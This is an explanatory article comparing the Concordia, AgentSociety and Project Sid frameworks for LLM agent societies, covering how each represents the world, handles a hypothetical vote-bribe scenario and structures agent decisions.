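# Concordia, AgentSociety and Project Sid: how their designs shape experiments on harm in populations of language-model agents

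## The three frameworks and what they were built for

Concordia, AgentSociety and Project Sid are three systems for simulating societies with large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Each system puts a group of characters into a shared world, has a language model decide what every character does next, and records what happens to the group. Google DeepMind released Concordia in December 2023. Altera, a start-up, published its report on Project Sid in October 2024, and a team at Tsinghua University followed with AgentSociety in February 2025. The three systems were built for different purposes, and none was meant mainly for studying harm. But experiments in all three bear on how a population of AI agents, or of simulated people, can go wrong.

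### From written rules to language models

Agent-based modelling is older than language models. An agent-based model is a computer program that simulates many separate actors, each with a way of reacting to its surroundings and to the others, to see what pattern results. Traditionally, the researcher writes those reactions as rules or equations. In a simple model of public opinion, each agent's opinion is a number between 0 and 1. When two agents meet, each one's number moves a little towards the other's, unless the two are too far apart. The researcher sets the size of the move and the maximum gap, then runs the model many times to see whether the population converges or splits into camps.

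Such models need little computing power and anyone can inspect their rules, but they leave out a great deal. Piao, Yan and colleagues object in *AgentSociety* (2025) that people exchange opinions in sentences, not numbers. Vezhnevets, Agapiou and colleagues, who designed Concordia, also find earlier models too simple. In *Generative agent-based modeling with actions grounded in physical, social, or digital space* (2023), they argue that agent-based models have mostly stayed so abstract that they rarely combine what behavioural economists know about real decisions with what other fields know about institutions.

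Both teams replace the written rule with a language model. On an agent's turn, the program sends the model a text describing who the agent is, what it remembers and what it can see, and the model's reply determines what the agent does. One such request and its reply make up a model call. Providers charge for calls by the token, a piece of text that is often only part of a word, and count the tokens in both the request and the reply. The simulation's base model is whichever language model answers the calls. (Elsewhere in AI, "base model" usually means a model that has not yet been trained to follow instructions.) From here on, an agent is a simulated actor whose decisions come at least partly from a language model.

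These agents are more flexible because they can haggle, lie, apologise or call a meeting without anyone having written a rule for it. But researchers no longer have a rule that explains the behaviour, and changing the base model may change the society. In Altera.AL's *Project Sid* (2024), for example, agents progressed well at gathering materials with GPT-4o, then OpenAI's newest model, but could not match that progress with older ones.

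An agent's mistakes can also persist and spread to other agents. Altera gives the example of a simulated villager who has no food but, when someone asks what he is eating, replies "a bagel". That answer goes into his later prompts as a fact, so he stops looking for something to eat. If he tells his neighbours about the bagel, the false claim goes into their prompts too.

### Harm that no single agent causes

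A developer can test one agent far more cheaply alone, so the reason to simulate a population is to study interaction. Suppose ten agents fish a pond that holds at most 100 fish, and whatever remains in the evening doubles overnight up to that limit. If each agent takes five fish a day, the pond is full again every morning. If each takes six, 40 fish remain on the first evening and 20 on the second, and on the third day the agents empty the pond and destroy their food supply. An inspector who examined any one of these agents would see only a modest catch and find nothing to object to.

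An emergent harm is a bad outcome that arises from the interaction between agents and that nobody could infer from the behaviour of a single agent. Piao and colleagues describe emergence in society similarly, giving political polarization and stock-market crashes as examples. The definition excludes much that looks alarming in a simulation. One of the sample scenarios that DeepMind published with Concordia is a small-town election in which one agent runs a smear campaign against a candidate. The smear is not emergent, because the experimenter put it there. If the townspeople embellished the story as they passed it on and ended up trusting no candidate, the embellishment and the distrust would be emergent.

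### A town of 25 agents

All three systems descend from a simulated town with 25 inhabitants, which Joon Sung Park and colleagues described in *Generative Agents* in 2023. The inhabitants kept daily routines, talked to one another and organised a party without a script. The town's lasting contribution was the design of its agents. *The Energy Society* (2026) summarises that design: the program stores an agent's experiences as sentences, retrieves those relevant to the present moment, periodically condenses them into more general reflections, and uses both to plan and act.

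Concordia adopted the memory system from Park's design, and Vezhnevets and colleagues say they wanted a more flexible and modular version of that design. The Tsinghua group calls Park's work pioneering. Altera used it as a benchmark for size, reporting that the largest experiments until then had involved 25 to 50 agents. That range applies only to agents with some freedom of action, since the same report mentions simulated social networks of up to 18,000 personas in more restricted settings.

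Simulating more than 25 agents requires compromises. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes a trade-off between computing power, running time, the number of agents and the accuracy of each agent's behaviour. It cites OASIS, a simulator of social-media platforms. OASIS supports up to a million agents, partly because some actions don't involve a model call and not every agent is active all the time. A simulation's population size is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how much model computation each agent uses.

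### Three different purposes

Concordia is a library for building simulations. It has no fixed world, so the researcher writes a scenario, and an entity called the Game Master, named after the storyteller in games like Dungeons & Dragons, determines what happens in it. Besides the election, the original examples included a small business and a dispute over damaged property. DeepMind also intended the library for testing real digital services on simulated users.

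With the second version, in July 2025, its developers set out whom they were building for. Vezhnevets, Matyas and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Actor Generative Artificial Intelligence as a Game Engine*, adapt an old classification of tabletop players and distinguish three kinds of user:

- The evaluationist wants to find out which AI system performs better, and needs standard scenarios, clear scores and repeatable conditions. The Concordia Contest at the NeurIPS conference in 2024 was of this type: it tested how well agents carried their strategies over to social situations that were new to them.
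- The dramatist wants a good story, with rich characters and satisfying turns, and will accept some inconsistency in how the world works to get it.
- The simulationist wants a small universe that runs honestly from its starting conditions, as a model of how real societies behave.

The developers see producing training data for other AI systems as common to all three, because the data must always suit some purpose.

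This classification matters for research on harm because a scenario tuned to be entertaining will tend to produce conflict, and conflict in it is weak evidence about anything else. One piece of software can mix these aims. The notes to Google DeepMind's *v2.4.0* (2026), the current release, record small changes to a social-media example "to get it to produce more interesting memes". Those changes make sense for a dramatist, but a simulationist who borrows the example to study how rumours spread would want to undo them, or at least know about them.

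AgentSociety has a narrower aim, which is to run social-science experiments that would be too expensive or ethically impossible with real people. It simulates a city with homes, jobs, prices and social ties. The paper reports on five topics: polarization, the spread of inflammatory messages, universal basic income, the shock of a hurricane, and urban sustainability. The first two concern collective harm, but Piao and colleagues use them to test whether simulated outcomes match what happens among humans. They conclude that the outcomes do match and speak of a "paradigm shift". The Concordia team was more guarded about such simulations, writing in 2023 that researchers had no agreed standard for deciding when the results carry over to real life, and that finding one should be the young field's first priority.

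AgentSociety stands out most for its scale. The paper reports more than 10,000 agents and 5 million interactions, including both those between agents and those with their environment. At the reported average of 500 interactions per agent per day, 5 million interactions cover about one day for 10,000 agents. According to *Agentic Large Language Models*, distributed computing and stricter control over what the agents do help the simulator reach this size.

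Project Sid studies AI agents in their own right rather than as stand-ins for people. Altera wanted agents that could live alongside humans, and it proposed "civilizational progress" as the ultimate test of their ability. Project Sid defines a civilization as a society with advanced institutions, seen in specialised roles, organised government and progress in fields such as science, art and commerce. The company put its agents into the video game Minecraft, gave them its own architecture, PIANO, and looked for professions, obedience to collective rules and the spread of religion. These measures track achievement, so a society that failed would mostly appear as a low score, which gives limited information about how it failed.

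Project Sid reports simulations of 10 to more than 1,000 agents, with 50 to 100 in a single society and 500 to 1,000 in civilizations made up of several societies. The runs with 1,000 agents broke down for timing-related reasons, which a later section explains. Several of the report's measurements come from much smaller groups. The main test of individual progress used 25 agents, placed too far apart to meet, and the study of long-term friendships and dislikes used 50.

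That difference of purpose affects what a harmful result would mean. If AgentSociety's citizens polarize, the finding matters because humans might do the same, so its validity depends on how closely the agents resemble humans. A finding that Project Sid's agents mislead one another is already about real AI agents, though only in Minecraft and with one base model. Concordia allows either reading, so the experimenter has to say which one applies.

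### What an outsider can obtain today

Anyone can install Concordia. Its package page lists version 2.4.0 as the current release, which DeepMind dates to 6 March 2026. Cloudsmith's *gdm-concordia* page gives the licence as Apache 2.0, which permits free use and modification. Users have to supply a language model and a second, smaller model that turns sentences into numbers so that the program can search an agent's memories. DeepMind says the library is not an officially supported Google product.

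Concordia's code has changed a good deal since the 2023 paper. In its announcement of version 2, the Cooperative AI Foundation (2025), which ran the NeurIPS contest, lists simpler memory handling, optional clocks and the ability to save and resume a simulation. Version 2.4.0 later added an engine that lets agents act at independent times. The United Nations University (UNU, 2026) has released a free web interface, with 38 templates, for people who do not program. It runs on a fixed copy of version 2.4.0 with two small patches to the Game Master, so its results may not exactly match those of the standard package.

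AgentSociety is also public, but the name now covers two different programs. Version 1 is the city simulator described in the paper. The AgentSociety documentation recommends version 2 for new work and keeps the old pages for people who maintain existing projects. Version 2 is a general research platform. According to the AgentSociety 2 documentation, some of its agents are the simulated subjects of surveys and experiments, as before, while others are research assistants that search the literature, propose hypotheses, design experiments and help draft the manuscript. Researchers now combine or write environment modules instead of using a ready-made city. The AgentSociety 2 package includes several classic games, among them a tragedy of the commons much like the pond above, and refers users who want the city to the old package.

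A reader who installs the recommended version of AgentSociety will not get the simulator that produced the published experiments. GitPedia's *AgentSociety* (2026), an automatic copy of the project's code page, lists 2.5.4, dated 9 June 2026, as the latest release and says that active work concentrates on version 2. Both versions carry the Apache licence, except for one commercial folder in version 1. Piao and colleagues revised their paper in April 2026, and the journal *iFuture* published it online on 27 July 2026, when the city simulator it describes was already the legacy version.

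By contrast, Altera.AL does not appear to have released the code for Project Sid. In June 2025, its public repository held only the report, a short introduction and a picture. Without the code, other researchers cannot rerun Altera's societies, swap the base model or check whether a result holds after a small change in the prompts.

The company began as LyfeGame, according to PYMNTS's *Is ‘Shortcut’ the New Excel?*, and made AI companions for Minecraft players before it turned to simulation. It has since moved on to selling an AI agent for Excel and analysis tools for professional investors. It is now called Fundamental Research Labs and is still led by its founder, Robert Yang.

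| | Concordia | AgentSociety | Project Sid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maker | Google DeepMind | Tsinghua University | Altera, now Fundamental Research Labs |
| First published | December 2023; version 2 in July 2025 | February 2025; paper revised April 2026 | October 2024 |
| World | Whatever the researcher writes, run by a Game Master | A simulated city | Minecraft |
| Largest population in the main paper | No headline figure; the 2025 report says the design can support thousands | More than 10,000 | More than 1,000, in runs that broke down |
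| Available to outsiders | Full code, version 2.4.0 | Full code: version 1 (city, legacy) and version 2 (research platform) | The report only |

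## How each framework represents the world

In all three systems, an agent can only attempt an action. Another part of the program determines whether the attempt succeeds, stores the result and informs other agents. Concordia mostly uses a language model for this, AgentSociety uses purpose-built simulators of a city, and Project Sid uses a Minecraft server. The difference matters for research on harm because agents can steal, bribe or cheat only if the simulated world has some way of representing those acts.

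### Concordia: the Game Master narrates the outcome

A Concordia agent submits a sentence about what it intends to do, such as "Alex makes breakfast". The Game Master responds with an event statement, a sentence that establishes what actually happened. In an example from Vezhnevets and colleagues, the attempt "Bob calls Alice" leads to the event statement "Bob called Alice, but she didn't respond". The Game Master stores the event statement in its memory as part of the world's history. Other agents learn of it through further sentences, called observations.

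Internally, the Game Master resembles an agent. It has a memory of past events and a set of components, which are reusable modules made of ordinary code, model calls or both. Each component looks after one aspect of the world, for example where everybody is. In the 2023 version of the library, the Game Master takes the agents in random order and handles each turn as follows:

1. The components update themselves and send the agent whatever it is entitled to know. The location component tells Alice that she is at the pub, but doesn't tell her where Bob is.
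2. The Game Master asks the agent what it does and receives the attempt.
3. The components read the attempt and can adjust before anything has happened.
4. Each component describes its part of the world in words. The Game Master combines these descriptions with the attempt, and its language model reasons its way to an event statement.
5. The components read the event statement and update again. At this point a component can also notify other agents who saw the event or felt its effects.
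6. The Game Master asks every component whether the episode should end. If none of them ends it, the next agent has its turn.

Vezhnevets and colleagues write the production of an event statement as a random draw:

e ~ p( · | f(z), a)

Here *a* is the attempted action, *z* is the components' descriptions of the world, *f* arranges those descriptions into a prompt, and *p* is the language model's probability distribution over possible replies. The event *e* is one sample from that distribution. The same attempt in the same circumstances can therefore succeed in one run and fail in another, and a change of wording can change the probability of success.

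The Game Master produces observations in a similar way, after the components have taken the event into account. If it determines that an agent did not notice the event, it sends that agent no observation. By default, a language model therefore decides both what happens in a Concordia world and which agents observe it. It also has to settle conflicts, such as when two agents reach for the last loaf of bread.

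### Grounded variables

A language model that narrates a market for fifty turns may lose track of who has how much money. Concordia addresses this with grounded variables. A component stores each variable's value in Python, updates it after relevant events and puts it into words whenever the Game Master needs it. If an agent attempts something that the value rules out, such as spending more money than it has, the Game Master can tell the agent that the action was invalid.

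The researcher chooses the variables for each experiment. Vezhnevets and colleagues suggest money and goods for a small business, votes for a local election, and the state of the lobster stock for a fishery. One of the original examples shows how the inventory component works by having agents buy and trade magic beans. A component can also contain an established scientific model. For example, a differential equation from biology could determine how the lobsters multiply, while the villagers argue about quotas in English.

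The library's simulated smartphone relies more heavily on code. A component checks each event statement for signs that somebody used a phone. When it finds one, it starts a second, temporary Game Master that handles only that agent and its phone. A language model then selects the app and function that fit the agent's sentence and fills in details such as the other participant's name. Ordinary code runs the function and creates a notification if needed. In the original example, Alice uses a calendar app this way to arrange a meeting with Bob.

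The researcher decides how much an app actually does. In the simplest case, the simulation only states that Bob planned a trip on a travel app. The log contains that sentence, but there is no itinerary that Bob could send to anyone. The researcher can also write a small program that imitates the app and keeps its own data, have a language model play the part of a service such as a search engine, or connect the simulation to the real service. This choice matters for experiments on online fraud, for example, because a coded app can deliver a fake invoice to a particular victim and keep a copy, while in a purely narrated app the invoice is only a phrase.

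At the strictest end, agents choose from a fixed list of actions instead of writing free text. UNU's web interface lets researchers set this list, and its Prisoner's Dilemma template offers only COOPERATE and DEFECT. A payoff matrix, a table with a score for every combination of choices, can then replace the narrator's judgement. This control takes effort to program. By UNU's count, DeepMind's standard examples with two to four agents need 1,100 to 1,300 lines of Python, and those with custom Game Masters and payoff logic need up to 1,600.

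UNU also uses the term "grounded variable" more loosely. After a simulation ends, its software can have a language model read the log and reconstruct the history of a variable such as morale or budget. A number reconstructed this way summarises what happened but did not constrain it. Readers of a Concordia experiment should therefore check whether code maintained the variable during the simulation.

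### AgentSociety: a city in three spaces

Piao and colleagues rely more on code and less on the language model. They argue that movement, social contact and spending correspond to objective things in the real world, and that a simulation based only on a model's general knowledge would reproduce that model's hallucinations. They therefore use code, not the model, to handle arithmetic and physical constraints. Their environment has urban, social and economic spaces, and it determines what an agent's journey costs or how much tax the agent pays.

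In AgentSociety's urban space, roads and larger areas such as residential districts come from OpenStreetMap, a free world map that volunteers maintain, and individual places such as shops come from the data company SafeGraph. An agent's destination depends partly on a formula that favours nearby and attractive places. The agent's program turns the intention to go there into a travel instruction, and route-planning software finds the way. The simulator then moves the agent in small time steps, updating its position, speed and acceleration.

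Traffic follows established models. A car's acceleration comes from the Intelligent Driver Model, which uses the car's speed and the gap to the vehicle ahead. Lane changes come from the MOBIL model, in which drivers weigh their own gain against the inconvenience to others. Pedestrians walk at a constant speed and obey the signals, buses keep to a timetable, and a central dispatcher sends the nearest free taxi. Each trip takes time, and some means of transport also cost money. A citizen cannot shorten a trip by describing it differently, because the simulated roads and traffic determine how long it takes.

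The social space is a network of ties that the researcher supplies. Each tie is a family bond, a friendship or a working relationship, with a strength from 0 to 100 that can change during the run. Citizens use these ties to decide whom to contact, and they interact by sending messages. The design focuses on online contact. Citizens who happen to be near each other can also meet, but the software reduces these meetings to messages.

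AgentSociety can place a supervisor between the sender and recipient of an online message, a program that stands in for a social-media platform's moderators. It inspects messages before delivery, filters them according to rules or algorithms that the researcher specifies, and can block a user or the connection between two users. Unlike a rebuttal, filtering keeps the message from ever reaching the recipient, who therefore cannot remember or forward it. Apart from this, the social space delivers messages without assessing their content, so the citizens who receive a rumour must judge whether it is true.

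The economic space records accounts for citizens, firms, the government and banks. A citizen's inclination to work determines their hours and monthly income, and their inclination to consume determines their monthly budget. Firms turn labour into goods and adjust wages and prices to supply and demand. The government deducts a progressive income tax. Banks pay interest on savings once a year, at a rate based on the Taylor rule, a standard formula that sets higher interest rates when inflation is above target. A statistics bureau reports figures such as real GDP, average working hours and consumption per head.

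Piao and colleagues acknowledge large gaps in this economy. Firms respond to total demand, but the simulator has no detailed goods market with competition and sudden shocks. Citizens receive wages, but there is no unemployment or pay negotiation. The model also omits how the government uses most of its revenue, and job changes, debt and investment are deferred to future work. A citizen can become poorer by working less but not by being laid off, so an experiment on whether mass redundancies lead to unrest would need a different labour market.

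### Project Sid: a game with fixed physics

Altera used the existing world of Minecraft, a game in which players move through a landscape made of blocks, which they dig up, turn into tools and build with. The server applies the same rules to everyone. Altera explains in *Project Sid* that it chose the game because it is open-ended and can support many players. An agent forms an intention in words, its software translates the intention into game actions such as mining or crafting, and the server carries them out if the conditions for them are met.

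Those conditions can be demanding because many of Minecraft's roughly 1,000 items depend on others. To mine a diamond, an agent needs an iron pickaxe, which requires iron smelted in a furnace with coal, which in turn requires simpler tools. An agent can't obtain a diamond just by claiming to have one. When 49 of Altera's agents gathered items for four hours, their combined collection levelled off at about 320 kinds, roughly a third of the total.

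The server stores the position of every block and the contents of every inventory and chest, but an agent perceives only a small part of this. Agents hear only nearby conversation, and when Altera measured how far a religion had spread, it added up the "hearable areas" around the agents who had mentioned it. Altera names the agents' lack of vision and poor spatial reasoning as the project's main limitation. The agents have trouble finding their way and building things together. For its experiments on village professions, Altera therefore wrote the locations of the farm, the mineral deposits, the pasture, the forest and the town hall into the agents' memories in advance.

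Minecraft guarantees the facts about objects and nothing about what agents say. Altera illustrates the problem with an agent, Abby, whose speech and actions come from separate model calls. Bob asks her for a pickaxe and she replies "Sure thing!", but the action she selects is to go exploring. Bob may then try to mine with a pickaxe that he does not have. The game won't let him, yet nothing in the game corrects his belief that Abby gave him one. (Altera's agent architecture tries to prevent such contradictions by making one decision govern both speech and action.)

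Minecraft has no built-in laws or elections either, so Altera added them. In its taxation experiment, the agents live under a written constitution, and every two minutes they receive a signal to put part of their belongings into a community chest within 20 seconds. A special agent, the Election Manager, collects opinions about the tax, turns them into proposed amendments, organises a vote and updates the constitution. The chest's contents are part of the game's physical state, but the law requiring deposits is text that has an effect only if the agents act on it.

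### A secret payment for a vote

A hypothetical bribe shows what these differences mean in practice. In Concordia's small-town election, Alice and Bob are running for mayor, Charlie runs the smear campaign against Alice, and two other residents have no agenda beyond voting. Suppose Charlie instead privately offers one of these two voters, whom we can call Dana, 20 coins to vote for Bob.

In a purely narrated version, Charlie's agent submits the sentence "Charlie quietly gives Dana 20 coins to vote for Bob". The Game Master might turn this into "Dana pockets the coins and agrees". The only record of the payment is that sentence in the Game Master's memory, and Charlie may never have had 20 coins. More seriously, Dana's agent has not decided anything. Vezhnevets and colleagues describe the Game Master as responsible for whatever the characters' voluntary actions do not determine, and accepting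 a bribe is surely voluntary. But Charlie's sentence already describes the gift as completed, and a language model continuing the story can easily add Dana's consent.

Whether the bribe stays secret is just as uncertain. The Game Master might narrate a neighbour walking past at the wrong moment, and by evening the whole town could be talking about it. That would be plausible, since secrets do leak in real towns. But how often they leak in the simulation would depend on how the base model tends to generate stories, which is not evidence of how often they leak in real life.

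A coded version avoids most of this. The researcher keeps money and votes as grounded variables and splits the transaction in two, so that Charlie makes an offer and Dana accepts or refuses it on her own turn. Code checks Charlie's balance and moves the coins only after Dana accepts. A payment app modelled on the calendar app could do this. The researcher can also let only Charlie and Dana observe the transfer. Dana can still take the money and vote for Alice, and the coded ballot would record that vote.

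In AgentSociety, Charlie would send Dana a message, and her own agent would write the reply, so she could refuse. The exchange would be visible only to the two of them and the supervisor, which could block it if the researcher had written a rule against vote-buying. Paying her would be harder to simulate, because Piao and colleagues describe money passing between citizens and firms, the government or the banks, but not from one citizen to another. A researcher would have to find a function for such transfers in the released code or add one. Without it, Charlie could write that he had paid and Dana could believe him, but their account balances would stay the same.

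None of the three spaces holds elections either. The nearest equivalent is a questionnaire that the platform can send to its citizens, which would record how Dana says she will vote. This is a considerable weakness for a study of vote-buying, since a bribed voter has good reason to lie about how she will vote.

In Project Sid, Charlie could pay in iron or bread, and the vote would be on a tax amendment, because that is what Altera's agents vote on. Agents can give each other items, as when a chef gives food to hungry agents in another *Project Sid* experiment. The server moves the item from one inventory to the other, so nobody can invent a payment, although Charlie can promise iron that he doesn't have. Dana can decline in conversation, but if Charlie drops the iron at her feet, she will pick it up by walking over it, as any Minecraft player would, and her inventory will look the same as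 if she had taken the bribe.

Any agent within hearing range could overhear the offer, but the neighbours cannot see, so they might miss the handover. The Election Manager's procedure handles Dana's vote separately, and nothing in the game connects the vote with the iron, so the researcher would have to establish the connection from the chat.

| | Concordia, narrated | Concordia, coded | AgentSociety | Project Sid |
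|---|---|---|---|---|
| Record of the payment | A sentence in the Game Master's memory | A balance in Python | None, unless the code has or gains a transfer between citizens | The two inventories on the server |
| Can Dana refuse? | Only if the Game Master leaves the decision to her | Yes, if acceptance is a separate action | Yes, in her reply | Yes in words, but she can still pick up the goods |
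| Can a payment be invented? | Yes | No, if code checks the balance first | In conversation, but not in the accounts | In conversation, but not in the inventories |
| Who can know of it? | Whoever the Game Master decides noticed | Whoever the researcher's rule names | Charlie, Dana and the supervisor | Charlie, Dana and anyone who overhears |

### Can a narrated world be objective?

Piao and colleagues object to text-based worlds in general. They write that such environments often rely on language models and can give agents some feedback, but that "their realism and objectivity remain questionable". They cite the simulators MATRIX and D2A, not Concordia, but the narrated version of Charlie's bribe has the same faults.

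Vezhnevets and colleagues do not address AgentSociety by name, but their account of Concordia's second version offers the answer that a designer can let the Game Master invent freely, hold it close to hard-coded rules, or choose anything in between. Most environments combine the two, using code for whatever the designer knows how to specify and the language model for the rest.

The answer works better for objectivity than for realism. An outcome is objective here if it doesn't depend on how the agent phrases its attempt or on which language model narrates. Money tracked in code is objective in this sense, because once the program has accepted Charlie's payment to Dana, 20 coins leave his balance and enter hers whichever model narrates.

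But errors can still occur when prose is converted into values for code. To process "Charlie slips Dana the money", the system has to extract an amount and a recipient. Concordia's phone uses a language model for this, and if the model picks the wrong amount, the code will transfer the wrong amount. The timing of checks can also cause errors. A component can inspect an attempt before the Game Master writes the event statement or inspect the statement afterwards. If the balance check comes afterwards, the Game Master's memory may already contain a sentence in which Dana received the money, while the ledger shows that she did not. Later narration could draw on either record.

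The objection can therefore apply to a particular experiment made with Concordia, but not to the library itself. The Game Master can follow hard-coded rules, but it may not have done so in a given election or market. Where an outcome did depend on narration, a researcher can at least measure how much the wording mattered. Vezhnevets and colleagues recommend varying details that should be irrelevant and checking that the results stay the same. For example, if Dana accepts the coins when Charlie "slips" them to her but refuses when he "hands" them to her, the result depends on the narrator's choice of verb.

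Coding the rules of a simulation does not make it realistic. AgentSociety's wages are objective, since anyone can inspect how the program calculates them, but they belong to an economy in which nobody loses a job. Piao and colleagues grant that Minecraft, as a rule-based game, gives richer and more objective feedback than text, but find that it falls short of real social life. The same criticism applies, less strongly, to their own labour market. AgentSociety also leaves simple behaviours, such as sleeping, to the language model instead of coding them.

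Narration may even be more realistic than coded rules where nobody has a usable equation, such as for how a proud neighbour reacts to a clumsy bribe. But Vezhnevets and colleagues warn that language models probably represent stereotypes of human groups, so researchers may end up studying the stereotypes. A narrated small-town election could reflect films about small towns more than any actual town. For research on vote-buying, it seems best to code what the study will count, the money and the ballots, and leave the persuasion to the agents.

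### Harms that nobody coded

In a coded world, an action cannot occur unless someone has written a function for it, no matter how strongly the agents are inclined towards it. The debate about realism tends to miss this weakness.

The design of AgentSociety's economic space rules out many harms. The government deducts income tax automatically, so citizens cannot evade it. In Project Sid, agents carry their tax to a chest and can bring less than they owe. AgentSociety does not explicitly model public spending, so officials have nothing to embezzle. Supply and demand determine wages and prices, so employers cannot withhold pay and firms cannot secretly agree to raise prices. There is also no debt, and therefore no predatory lending. The streets are unusually safe too, because drivers follow standard traffic models and pedestrians wait for the signal.

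Speech is the main exception. Citizens write their messages freely, so they can lie, threaten, flatter and pass on rumours without anyone having coded these behaviours. The design therefore suits the simulator's experiments on polarization and inflammatory content, which both depend on messages. However, a peaceful economy in AgentSociety would not show that the citizens are honest with money, since they have had so little opportunity to be dishonest.

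Minecraft leaves more room for physical harm. Players can attack one another, empty a chest or burn down a wooden house. An agent's software narrows this range, because the agent can only do what its skills allow and cannot see its target. The game also does not classify any action as wrong. Taking bread from a chest is the same action whether the bread belongs to the agent or to a neighbour, and the server records that the bread moved. To count thefts, a researcher has to define who owns what and compare that with the record. Debts, contracts and promises exist only in what the agents say and remember.

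In a narrated Concordia world, an agent can attempt any harm it can describe, including ones the researcher never thought of, which is a considerable advantage for exploratory work. But the base model can impose unwritten limits. Developers train most commercial language models to avoid harmful content, and a Game Master that runs on such a model might make bribes fail or be discovered more often than they would in reality. A researcher could then mistake this effect for evidence that small towns are resilient. One check is to give the Game Master a different model from the agents, which UNU's interface allows, and see whether the bribes still fail.

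A fixed list of actions limits agents in the same way a coded world does. An agent that can only answer COOPERATE or DEFECT cannot offer anyone money. Adding "BRIBE" to the list would allow it, but would also strongly hint that bribery is part of the game, and some agents would presumably choose it for that reason alone. A general function that transfers any amount to any other agent is a better solution. Agents could use it for gifts, loans and shared bills as well as bribes, so the idea of bribing someone would have to come from them.

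## How an agent decides what to do

An agent's own idea of offering a bribe has to come from the process that produces its decisions. In all three systems, that process depends on a language model that stores nothing about the agent between calls, so each request must include all the relevant information about Charlie or Dana. The designs differ in how they assemble the request, how much of the decision they leave to formulas, and what goals they assign to the agent.

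### Concordia: what would a person like this do?

Concordia bases its agents on the political scientists James March and Johan Olsen's account of human choice, in which people generally act as if they had asked themselves what kind of situation they are in, what kind of person they are, and what such a person does in such a situation. Vezhnevets and colleagues hypothesise that a language model can answer these questions fairly realistically if it is given the agent's history, because it has absorbed so much human culture. One of the library's original examples uses agents built with only these three questions to simulate four friends snowed in at a pub, two of whom are arguing about a crashed car.

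An agent's complete history would not fit into a request, so components select and condense it. In the second version of the library, which Vezhnevets and colleagues described in 2025, a decision proceeds as follows:

1. The engine, the program loop that asks agents for actions and applies the results, passes on new observations, and the agent's memory stores them.
2. The engine requests an action, for example by asking what Dana does in the next hour. The request also sets the form of the answer, which can be free text, a choice from a list or a number.
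3. The context components work in parallel, and each contributes a piece of text. One may have the model describe what kind of person Dana is, based on her memories, while another uses ordinary code to work out how long ago she last ate.
4. The acting component combines these pieces and returns the decision. Every agent has exactly one acting component, which returns exactly one action per step.
5. All components learn of the decision and can update themselves. A planning component might now mark a task as done.

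An agent takes one action per step, but a step can represent a minute or a month, which makes the limit less restrictive. Having a single acting component also helps with experiments, because a researcher can replace it without changing the context components and test whether Dana still takes the bribe when she has the same information but a different way of deciding.

The 2023 paper states the process formally as two random draws:

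a_t ~ p( · | f^a(z_t))

z^i_{t+1} ~ p( · | f^i(z_t, m_t))

Here *t* is the step and *p* is again the language model's probability distribution over replies. The agent's working memory, *z_t*, consists of the current states of all its components. The state of component *i*, *z^i_t*, is a statement such as "Alice is at work". The long-term memory, *m_t*, is a set of sentences that includes the latest observations. The function *f^a* arranges the component states into the prompt for an action, in the simplest case by placing them one after another, and *f^i* produces the prompt that updates component *i*. The first line samples an action *a_t* using the working memory, and the second samples each component's next state using both memories.

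Long-term memory appears only in the second line, so a memory can influence an action only if some component retrieves it. Suppose Charlie threatened Dana last week. If no component retrieves her memory of the threat on election day, she votes as if it had never happened, and an observer might wrongly conclude that she was brave.

Both lines also vary randomly between runs. The model may describe Dana as "honest" in one run and "practical" in another, from identical memories, and her later actions will build on that description. A designer can reduce this drift by updating some components less often. The 2023 code updated components concurrently in no guaranteed order, so if Dana's plan should follow from her goal, the researcher has to make the program update the goal first.

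### AgentSociety: needs, moods and plans

Concordia lets the researcher choose an agent's components, whereas AgentSociety gives every citizen the same psychology. Piao and colleagues believe that a language model's common sense is not enough to imitate a social being, so they add theories from several social sciences.

A citizen's memory has three parts. The profile contains stable facts such as name, age, education and personality. The status contains values that change, including current needs and finances. The stream memory is a timeline with two tracks. The event flow records what happened, when and where, and the perception flow records what the citizen thought and felt about it. If a friend cancels dinner, the cancellation goes into the event flow and the citizen's disappointment goes into the perception flow, with a link to the cancellation.

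Citizens also have scores for their emotions and opinions. After an event, the model picks a word for the citizen's emotional state, writes a sentence with a related thought, and rates the citizen's sadness, joy, fear, disgust, anger and surprise from 0 to 10. A separate score from 0 to 10 records how strongly the citizen supports or opposes a topic such as gun control.

In AgentSociety, needs give a citizen a reason to act. Piao and colleagues rank these needs after Abraham Maslow's hierarchy, which puts food and rest at the bottom and personal growth near the top. The ranking changes with the citizen's actions, outside events and the citizen's state of mind. To turn a need into a plan, AgentSociety by default draws on Icek Ajzen's theory of planned behaviour, in which people's intentions depend on how they feel about an action, whether others would approve and how easy it seems. A researcher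 could make a similar agent in Concordia, whose developers sketch how to implement the theory with components.

The full cycle has five steps:

1. The agent's program reads the status and determines an action. A citizen who needs company and is in a good mood might start a conversation.
2. The environment returns feedback, such as whether the citizen reached a party despite the weather.
3. The program adds the event and the feedback to the event flow, and the citizen's reaction to the perception flow.
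4. The emotion and cognition modules assess the outcome and update the citizen's feelings and attitudes, which then affect later needs and actions.
5. Events that the citizen did not cause, such as a storm, go through the same memory process.

Citizens choose whom to message partly by what the other person knows, so someone worried about security would write to a friend in the police. The model writes more formally to colleagues than to close friends, and the sender's emotions also affect the tone.

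Piao and colleagues give one citizen's day as an example. The citizen works in the morning under the need "safe", shops for lunch when "hungry", and messages a friend at 13:30 under the need "social". After dinner the citizen browses the web and plays video games under the need "whatever". The needs seem to produce a believable sequence of activities, but the recorded thoughts are less believable. The citizen spends the morning resentful while thinking, "Sequential task execution ensures workflow integrity".

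### Choosing a destination by formula

Many plans require a trip, and here AgentSociety takes part of the decision away from the language model. The program derives an intention from the need, selects a suitable type of place, and limits the distance according to factors such as the citizen's age and the weather. A formula called the gravity model then gives the probability of each remaining destination:

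P_ij = (S_j / D_ij^β) / Σ_k (S_k / D_ik^β)

P_ij is the probability that a citizen at place *i* goes to place *j*. S_j is the attractiveness of place *j*, and D_ij is its distance from place *i*. The exponent β determines how strongly distance deters citizens. The sum runs over all the places under consideration, so the probabilities add up to 1.

Suppose a citizen who wants company can choose between a café, a park and a shopping centre, with these invented values:

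| Place | Attractiveness | Distance | Probability if β = 1 | Probability if β = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Café | 20 | 1 km | 25% | 50% |
| Park | 40 | 2 km | 25% | 25% |
| Shopping centre | 160 | 4 km | 50% | 25% |

With β = 1, the three places score 20, 20 and 40, and the shopping centre accounts for half of the total. With β = 2, they score 20, 10 and 10, and the café has the highest score. If heavy rain limits the trip to 1 km, only the café remains, so its probability rises to 100%.

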